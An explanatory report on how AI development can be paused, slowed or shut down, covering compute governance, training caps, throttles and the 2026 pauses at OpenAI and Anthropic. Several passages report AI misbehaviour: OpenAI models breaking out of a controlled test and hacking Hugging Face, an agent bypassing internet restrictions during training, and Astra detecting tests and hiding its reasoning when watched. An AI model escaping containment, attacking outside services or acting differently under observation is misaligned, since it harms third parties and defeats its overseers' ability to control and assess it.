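# Pausing, slowing and shutting down AI: how oversight rules define each, and who decides when a delay is really a shutdown

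## How AI work can be stopped, and why the name of the stop matters

Governments and companies that consider an advanced AI system dangerous can pause work on it, slow the work, or shut it down. A pause ends on a set date or when a set condition is met, and leaves the developer able to resume. It is also called a hold or a delay, and the general term is deferral. A slowdown limits the rate or size of the work but lets it continue. A shutdown either has no provision for resuming or lasts until resuming is no longer feasible. A suspension that covers many developers at once is usually called a moratorium.

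Bills before the US Congress in late 2026 use most of this vocabulary. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) lists several. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt deployment of higher-risk models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order temporary slowdowns or termination. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safeguards.

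A pause can be hard to classify in practice, even though a ninety-day pause and a permanent ban are easy to tell apart on paper. A pause can outlast the project it interrupts, and a company can announce one while most of its research continues. Somebody then has to decide what kind of measure it really is, and the answer can change which rules apply.

### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, then put it to use. The work can be stopped at any of five points in this process.

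In pretraining, the first stage, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text and other data. This takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs, working together as one cluster. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them in its largest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stop at this stage leaves the cluster idle. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so in a short interruption they lose time and still pay rent, but lose little finished work.

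An order that stops only final training runs also leaves most research untouched. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The share may well differ at other companies and in other years.

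Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such later training typically needs much less computing than pretraining. Reinforcement learning has since become a large undertaking. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its "largest planned frontier RL run" while smaller training went on. Stopping at this stage leaves the pretrained model intact and usable. Models also run code and send requests during reinforcement learning, so an accident can happen before any customer uses the product.

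The next stage is internal use, when staff run the model inside the company, often as an agent that writes code or carries out experiments. Running a trained model is called inference. Sastry and colleagues warned that serious risks could arise without any outside release, and could even be worse inside the company, where a model may have easier access to private code and its own weights. A stop that covers only training and release leaves these risks in place. OpenAI distinguished training from internal inference when it ended an 11-day halt on 1 October 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming both reinforcement learning and internal inference.

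A stop at public release postpones the launch. Training, testing and internal use may all continue, and the company can build the successor while it waits. The timing of the stop matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights for anyone to download, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

The last stage is continued running, when the model serves users from data centres. Sastry and colleagues reported that this already took most of the world's AI computing. Stopping a model at this stage affects its customers. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that work that depends on a model could break down overnight. In the same article, Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security firm, made the more basic objection that AI also runs on phones, laptops and networks, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting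 it down.

An instruction to "stop the model" must specify a stage before anyone can follow it. It may need to specify several, because a developer who halts pretraining can often use the same chips for reinforcement learning or for serving customers.

### Computing power as the lever

Many plans for enforcing a stop work through computing power, or compute, which includes the chips, data centres and cloud services on which every stage depends. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling these resources. Sastry and colleagues argued for it by comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably take the copies back. Because chips are physical, an inspector can count them, an owner can lock others out, and capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to anyone else.

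Few companies also make AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, held 67% of the world market for contract chipmaking at the end of 2024, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, and a far larger share of the market for advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. A determined government might still put a site underground, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

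Regulators can use this lever in several ways, of which the compute threshold has had the most attention. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations, or the cost of performing them, above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that rate, together they do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass 10^26 in about 29 days. A developer can calculate this before the run begins, so a regulator can be told about the run in advance.

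*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, argues that a threshold should serve as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. Compute is only a rough measure of danger, and better algorithms keep reducing how much compute a capable model needs. Thresholds have had mixed success as policy. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed a bill that combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost above $100 million. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold, which the European Commission can update without a full vote of Parliament. Because algorithms keep improving, a pause that bans training above a fixed threshold gets looser every year that nobody lowers the threshold.

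Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before using a large amount of compute, and the regulator can stop a project by refusing or by not answering. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues fear that licensing would shield incumbents from competition and let them capture the regulator.

Export controls apply to whole countries. US rules of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. Such controls restrict new supply but leave the buyer's existing chips running, so they slow a country's AI work more than they stop it.

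In principle, an authority could also stop AI work by withholding either the permits or the power allocation that a large data centre needs. Cutting off electricity to a working site would be much cruder, since most data centres also run computing unrelated to AI.

Orders to cloud providers look more precise. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer refused to cooperate, an authority could therefore order its cloud providers to cut off its compute. That would not work on Google or Meta, which mostly own the chips they use.

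All these controls are weaker once a model has been trained. Training at the frontier takes a huge cluster, but running a single copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and someone who stole the weights would run it without applying for a licence. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on deployment alone would come too late for the most severe risks.

### Ordered, voluntary and automatic stops

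A public authority imposes an ordered stop, and the developer must obey. In a voluntary stop, the developer chooses the stage, the length and the wording of the announcement, as OpenAI did in its 2026 pauses. Stops required by a company's own safety policy fall between the two. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because its preparedness framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI both wrote and applied that rule.

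An automatic stop takes effect without anyone having to decide on it at the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes chips with built-in limits on computation, chips that run only under a valid licence, and hardware that can switch off large clusters when they pass a set threshold. It concedes that some of these measures, especially the hardware changes, are not ready. The paper calls the scheme a "Compute Pause Button" and describes its purpose as a temporary halt to training above a threshold, but it also says the scheme would make dangerous development technically infeasible, which sounds more permanent. A limit built into a chip is a pause only if it is designed with a way to lift it.

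### What depends on the label

In many regulated industries, an authority can impose a short suspension more easily than a closure, and a law on AI could work the same way. It might let an inspector suspend a training run for a few weeks but leave permanent closure to a minister or a court. The suspension could begin at once on reasonable suspicion, while a closure would require advance notice, a written case and stronger evidence.

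The difference between a hold and a shutdown could do the most harm on appeal. If the law treats a hold as provisional, a court may decline to hear a challenge until the authority makes a final decision. The challenge may then never be heard if the authority keeps renewing the hold instead of making that decision.

Even a partial halt could also be very expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. Whether the state must compensate a company for any of the loss may depend on whether it delayed the business or ended it.

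People outside the dispute also act on the label. A customer may keep its contract if it hears of a pause, but would look for a replacement if it heard of a shutdown. Another government that is deciding whether to hold back its own developers needs to know whether a pause abroad has stopped any work.

### Two ways to get the name wrong

Suppose a regulator orders Larch, an invented start-up, to hold its training run for 60 days while officials review its security. Nobody specifies what Larch must show to pass, and the regulator renews the order twice. By then Larch's cloud provider has rented the chips to another customer, half the research team has taken other jobs, and the investors have declined to put in more money. The regulator lifts the hold on day 180, but Larch can no longer resume the run. It never got the hearing that the law requires before a closure, because the order was officially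 only a hold.

This is a disguised shutdown, a measure that is called a delay or a slowdown but has the effect of a shutdown. The term describes what the measure did, so it applies even if the officials were sincere.

The opposite error is the nominal pause, in which most of the supposedly paused work continues. Merrow, a much larger invented company, announces after an accident that it has "paused development" of its next model. It has halted only the final pretraining run, which would have used a tenth of its research computing, the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Merrow moves those chips to its experiments and has its current model write code for the new one. Three months later it begins the final run with a better training recipe and finishes on the original date.

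A narrow pause is not nominal if the developer is open about how narrow it is. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it said that smaller-scale training, other research and customer products were continuing (Fortune, 2026). Merrow's fault was using the word "development".

Both errors are tempting. An authority that calls its order a delay may get a lighter procedure, with less proof required, a quicker start, and perhaps no appeal or compensation to pay. Political pressure can create the same temptation. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representatives Brett Guthrie and Ted Lieu rejected any slowing of AI development in October 2026, at an event where both backed a requirement for switches that could stop dangerous systems. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the whole field and the other individual systems, but they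 suggest that an official who wants to restrain AI has reason to choose words carefully.

A developer wants a pause to sound major to a worried public and minor to investors. If it has quietly given up on a model, "delayed" is the more comfortable word for both audiences. When the pause is ordered, the developer can instead have a reason to overstate it. A developer under a genuine 60-day hold may tell a court that the hold amounts to a closure, because a closure would bring a hearing and possibly compensation. Neither side's description would settle the question, so the court would have to check whether the chips, staff and saved weights are still there, and what the developer must do to start again.

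## Deferral: what makes a stop temporary

Whether a stop is a deferral depends on what work stops, when it stops, what date or event ends it, who decides that the event has happened, and what keeps the developer able to resume.

A stop is a deferral rather than a shutdown if it has an end and the work can resume. If either is missing, the stop is a shutdown, even if it was announced as a pause. The end can be a condition, but only if someone has the authority to declare it met. The scope shows how much the pause stopped, and the start date is needed to check how long it lasted.

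If a stop lasts until a condition is met, such as "until the system is secure", someone has to judge when that has happened, and whoever does so controls how long the stop lasts. A fixed end date requires no such judgement. Announcements often give only a minimum, such as "at least six weeks". A minimum is useful in a voluntary pause, where the developer is the one tempted to resume early, but a developer under an official order needs a maximum.

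A broader stop is also harder to resume from. A company that stops all work can lose the staff and rented chips it needs to restart, which is how Larch's run ended. A company that stops one training run can use both on other work and resume quickly, but it may then make up the lost time, as Merrow did.

### The six months of 2023

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. The signatories wanted the pause to start immediately and be open to outside verification, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act.

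The letter's request defined a pause better than its reputation suggests. It specified a scope, a start and a minimum length of six months, and the laboratories would have kept everything they needed to resume. But "more powerful than GPT-4" needs a measure, such as training compute or test scores, and a developer cannot always tell before training how powerful a model will be. The letter also did not say who would decide whether six months had been enough.

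The organisers of a debate later in 2023, among people who all thought AI dangerous, could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause, according to *Pause For Thought*, an account by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have expired before it stopped anything.

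Critics also worried that chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could jump to much larger models in one step when it ended, with less chance to find faults on the way. This is known as compute overhang. Another worry was that careful companies would be the most likely to obey, which would let careless ones catch up. But a pause would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. Alexander accepted that benefit but thought a simple six-month pause made poor use of it.

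Advocates of one alternative, a "surgical" pause, would start it just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and base its length on the lead over rivals. If China were two years behind, the pause could last slightly less than two years. But people may not know at the time how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

A "regulatory" pause ends with an event. David Manheim, one of the participants, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would fast-track small systems and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Under his proposal, a ban on one type of dangerous system could last indefinitely, but the specialists involved in governing it could relax it once they agreed that the type was safe. The ban is formally a deferral because it has an end condition and a decider, but it is a deferral in practice only if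 the specialists can be satisfied. Alexander thought over-cautious regulators might slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it completely.

### OpenAI's August pause and the longer hold

By 2026 the companies were stopping some of their own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both as reasons for the stops in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described the whole episode as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling", but it had made several separate stops.

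Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work job by job. Some jobs restarted under new controls, while others waited for further changes, such as stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems. Much of the Astra work was still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research and alignment research (work on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). This stop had the most concrete end condition of all the August stops, because an engineer could check whether a given job met the new requirements.

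The pause that made headlines covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. It lasted two weeks, while OpenAI tested and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The post described the pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so outsiders could not check it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" first, but did not say how much more. According to a later post, *Path to Astra*, it restarted the run on 28 August.

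Evidence of alignment is hard to judge even in good faith. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That decision was about a release rather than a held run, but anyone deciding whether there is enough evidence of alignment to lift a hold faces the same problem.

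OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for much shorter stops. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The hold on the largest run also required OpenAI to show safety, but the company left itself free to decide how much evidence was enough.

The August stops were still real deferrals. OpenAI was open about the work that continued, and wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

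### The September pause and its dates

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions on internet access. The incident happened on 20 September, the date that IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* both cite from OpenAI's own report. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which may be a typo for 20. The Tribune's count of an 11-day halt ending on 1 October also fits the later date, since a halt from 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

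OpenAI first stopped only the run in which the incident happened. It later decided to pause other work and announced that on 25 September, so the main, wider pause lasted between six and 11 days.

The scope of the pause is harder to settle. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training stopped, including pretraining. If it applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools during pretraining. Much of the press took the broader reading, but NDTV reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, which fits the narrower reading somewhat better. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API ran as normal, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

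OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, which someone else could check, and it had to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. The red-teaming condition had no pass mark, so a literal reading would let OpenAI meet it by carrying out the attacks, whatever they found. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws in the defences, and that OpenAI fixed them before resuming.

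OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, a delay at least twice as long as the pause itself. A rival or a government that had held back because OpenAI had stopped would have spent those three weeks relying on a pause that was already over. People who act on a deferral need to hear about its end as promptly as its beginning.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He wanted to improve security and alignment first, and expected the delay to last at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic would extend the delay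 if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe development is possible. Postponing one run at one company is consistent with that view, and it is still a deferral even if he prefers to talk of pacing.

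A six-week delay can matter because leads in AI are short. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that the gap between the leading US companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If a company's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

Anthropic had specific uses for the time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company was also moving the training of sensitive models to isolated clusters, where the weights would be harder to steal.

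But smaller-scale research went on. Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that this research would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. The finished model should therefore arrive less than six weeks late, unless Anthropic extends the delay. The change in the finishing date is the best measure of how nominal a pause is, but only the company knows the original schedule, and it may not know it very precisely.

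The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. A run that has not begun is easy to start later because there is nothing to restore, but it is also hard to verify as a pause because no cluster has visibly stopped.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, and accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay more than a month before presenting it to the public as a safety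 measure.

Anthropic announced two smaller deferrals with the main one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into greater capabilities, although safety, security and alignment research is exempt. This has a fixed term, but its scope depends on which projects the company counts as safety work. (Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, as a speed limit on AI that improves itself.)

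The other measure was a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" and notes that Anthropic had kept releasing updates to its top models. Two of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Tech Trenches, the pause covered only some newer models, until the filters that catch misuse improved. Someone who read only the Scripps headline could easily have thought the pause was broader.

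| Stop | What stops | From | Until | Who decides | What keeps resuming possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | At least six months later | Nobody named | Laboratories keep staff, chips and models | A deferral on paper, which no leading laboratory adopted |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | No date published | Two weeks later | OpenAI | Other research and products continue | Deferral, narrow and openly so |
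| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | One planned reinforcement learning run | No date published | "More evidence" of alignment; restarted 28 August | OpenAI | Smaller-scale training continues | Deferral with a vague end condition |
| OpenAI's September pause | Tool-using work on the most capable models, possibly all their training | Between 20 and 25 September | Gap closed and more red-teaming done; resumed 1 October | OpenAI | Products keep running | Deferral, with one run ended for good |
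| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next model | November, the planned start | January at the earliest | Anthropic | The run has not begun | Deferral, partly offset by other research |

### Shelved releases and abandoned runs

OpenAI permanently ended the training run in which the September incident took place. Business Standard quotes the company as saying, "We will not resume training this particular model." 北京商报 adds that OpenAI would begin a new run with more measures to keep the model aligned. The company therefore shut down the run but deferred the project it belonged to, and an announcement that mentioned only one of these would mislead.

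GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September over safety concerns from its own researchers, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI had "shelved" the model. "Halted" suggests that the release may still happen, while "shelved" suggests that it probably won't. KTVU's account doesn't settle the matter, because it gives neither a new release date nor a condition for release.

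"GPT-6.1 Astra" can refer to the base model produced by pretraining, the version OpenAI made from it by further training, or the public launch of that version. A company can cancel the launch and still use the base model to train something else. If OpenAI did this and later released a better-behaved model from the same base, it would have ended one version and deferred the arrival of a new Astra, while keeping all the results of pretraining. If it dropped the base model as well, it would lose far more, although the public would have seen the same cancelled launch. Whether the cancellation is a deferral or a shutdown therefore depends on what happens to the base model and the version, and OpenAI could mostly settle the question by saying whether it will use either again.

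A release postponed without a new date can still go ahead. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that the company set no new date and wanted more safety checks first. It released the model the following month. In July, an outsider could only have judged provisionally whether the delay was temporary, and the same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra until OpenAI releases, replaces or abandons it.

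Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, then released it. This four-month delay was the longest of these stops. Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches.

A model already on the market can also be deferred. Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026. That was too short to be a shutdown, but the length does not show whether Anthropic could end the suspension at will or needed someone else's permission. If it needed permission, it would have had to know what to prove, to whom, and where to appeal a refusal.

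### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise in advance to pause if certain things happen. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by danger into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards at each level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that if a model was too risky, the company would not release it until those safeguards were in place.

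The policy came close to a test in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei put off the launch for testing while he was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. Had the model reached the third level before the safeguards were ready, the policy would have required a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The deferral was short and clear in scope, and its end depended on a factual finding about the model. Anthropic was judging its own model under pressure to launch, but it still waited.

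However, a company that writes its own rules can also change them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete found that the promised definition was incomplete. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised were still missing.

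Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, weakened the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Amodei is right that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise will seldom require a pause, unless a few months counts as a significant lead. Tech Trenches had complained in June about another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would.

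OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the rules that made it slow work on Astra in August. Under the 2025 version, the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez describes. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met those conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another revision of the framework was under way in August.

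The companies have a serious reason for such clauses. Rodriguez argues that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, the same month might put OpenAI several months behind. A company that expects this has little reason to promise an unconditional pause. If it paused alone, the least careful developer might take the lead.

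Such promises still do little to get a pause started. Suppose two companies each promise to pause unless the other carries on. Once both are pausing, neither promise lapses and the pause can hold. But if both are racing, both promises have lapsed and neither company breaks its word by continuing, so one has to stop first without the protection of the clause. Amodei did not make Anthropic's delay in November depend on what rivals did, so for those six weeks, at least, the company went further than its written promise.

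Amodei also promises, with no condition about rivals, that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He gives no test for that belief and no conditions for resuming, so this is closer to a promise of shutdown than of deferral. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice if safe development had become impossible, or why he thinks it would then stop.

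## Slowing: caps, throttles and speed limits

A slowdown lets work continue, so someone has to decide how slow it should be instead of when it may resume. That decision depends on what the rule limits. A cap limits the total computation that goes into one model. A throttle limits computation per second, or a running system's access to users, tools and networks. A speed limit restricts how fast AI systems' capabilities may rise, however much computation they use.

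A developer can obey any one of these rules while ignoring the other two. Under a cap, a company with enough chips could finish the largest permitted run in a week and start another. Under a throttle, it could train a model of any size if it were willing to wait. Under a speed limit, it could run every chip it owns at full power, as long as its models did not improve too quickly.

### Caps on a training run

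Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a detailed cap in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would prohibit using more than 10^27 operations to train a model, or more than 10^20 operations a second to run one, until an international agreement lifted the limits. A cluster of 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second would take about 290 days to reach the training limit.

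Developers would estimate the size of a run before starting it. Companies in the US would register every run above 10^25 operations, and whoever holds the chips would report how much computation the chips had performed. Large clusters would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about their use. Below the cap, developers would still face safety rules, but they could train any number of models at any speed.

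What counts toward a cap matters as much as the size of the cap. Aguirre counts fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any larger model whose outputs helped to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Otherwise a company could train a huge model, copy much of its ability into a small one, and declare only the small one. He does not count models that were tried and discarded, so the cap would not limit the experiments a company uses to find better training methods.

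### The arithmetic of a throttle

The AI Kill Switch Act's temporary slowdowns would count as throttles, since they would act on a system that is already running. The authority might limit a developer to a tenth of its chips, or cap the number of requests a model can answer. The developer may continue everything it was doing, but more slowly. Cloud providers could measure their customers' use, since they already do so to bill them. Inspectors would have to measure it at companies that own their chips.

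For a training run of fixed size, the time needed is the time at full power divided by the share of power allowed. A run that takes 90 days at full power takes 180 days at half power, 900 days (about two and a half years) at a tenth, and 9,000 days (nearly 25 years) at a hundredth. An order to cut power to a hundredth differs from an order to cut it to a tenth only in the number, but it would in effect shut the run down, because nobody would keep a training run going for 25 years.

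A developer whose training run is heavily throttled would finish sooner by stopping the run and waiting for better methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a three-month run were throttled to a hundredth of its computing power, the developer could wait about three years, train an equally good model in about one, and finish after four years instead of 25. At a tenth of its power, it could wait 11 months and finish in 22 months instead of 30. This assumes that the throttle doesn't slow research into better methods, but it probably would, because experiments need chips too. A severe throttle can therefore lead a developer to end a run and delay the project, even if nobody ordered it to do either.

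Whether a throttled project survives depends partly on whether its rivals are throttled too. If leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a model that arrives two years late is worth little to a company whose rivals kept going. If the same throttle applied to all of them, the model might still be the best in the world when it arrived. A cut to a tenth could therefore amount to a shutdown if it were ordered for one company, but only a slowdown if it were ordered for the whole industry.

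No percentage of normal power works in every case as the line between slowing and shutdown. Suppose a law treated any cut to below 10% as a shutdown. A fine-tuning job that takes three days at full power would still finish in a month at 10%. Even a drastic cut can be a mild measure if it is short. A 30-day throttle to 1% would count as a shutdown under this law, but it would set a long run back by slightly less than 30 days, and the run would then continue as before.

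A system also needs a minimum number of chips to run at all. If one copy of a model needs a few dozen chips and its developer has 1,000, a cut to 1% leaves ten, which is too few to hold the model, so it stops running entirely. A percentage cap can also restrict a company less than it appears to if it applies to whatever the company owns at the time, because a company that doubles its stock of chips doubles its allowance.

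The projected finishing date is a better guide than the percentage. A regulator could compare the date with and without the throttle, and ask whether the developer would still have a reason to finish. That takes judgement, and the developer has an interest in saying no.

### What "pacing the frontier" means

Most slowdown proposals of late 2026 use the word "pacing". In its introduction, the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* applies the word to any intentional slowing of AI development, and names the use of AI to design better AI as the main point in dispute. Amodei means something milder. He says companies would not have to halt training or technical progress, but would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

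*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most usable definition of pacing, "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction. At least in principle, one can test whether a rule does this by choosing a capability level, estimating when developers would have reached it without the rule, and checking whether the rule changes that date.

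They were responding to an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed in late July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They left open when to use those tools to slow development, and by how much.

Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose some pacing immediately, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. They wrote their four options in less than a week and call them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Under this pause, a company might have to use all its compute to serve outside customers. The pause would be a deferral, and the group sees it as a stopgap until regulators have rules that let training resume.

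Another option is to divide up the company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research done in the open. If both are shares of the total, at most 5% is left for private work on better models. A company that had been using half its compute for that work would have at most a tenth as much for it, and a 90-day training run would take at least 900 days unless the company gave the run a larger share of what remained.

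Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares. They would check that the company had published each project's code and results, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether the project was really about safety, which is often unclear. A company has little reason to hide valuable capability research in work that its rivals can read. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the required shares, tightening the throttle if progress remained too fast.

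Alternatively, companies could wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They could still train and sell new models. This would slow progress and delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage the research or shape its successor to suit itself.

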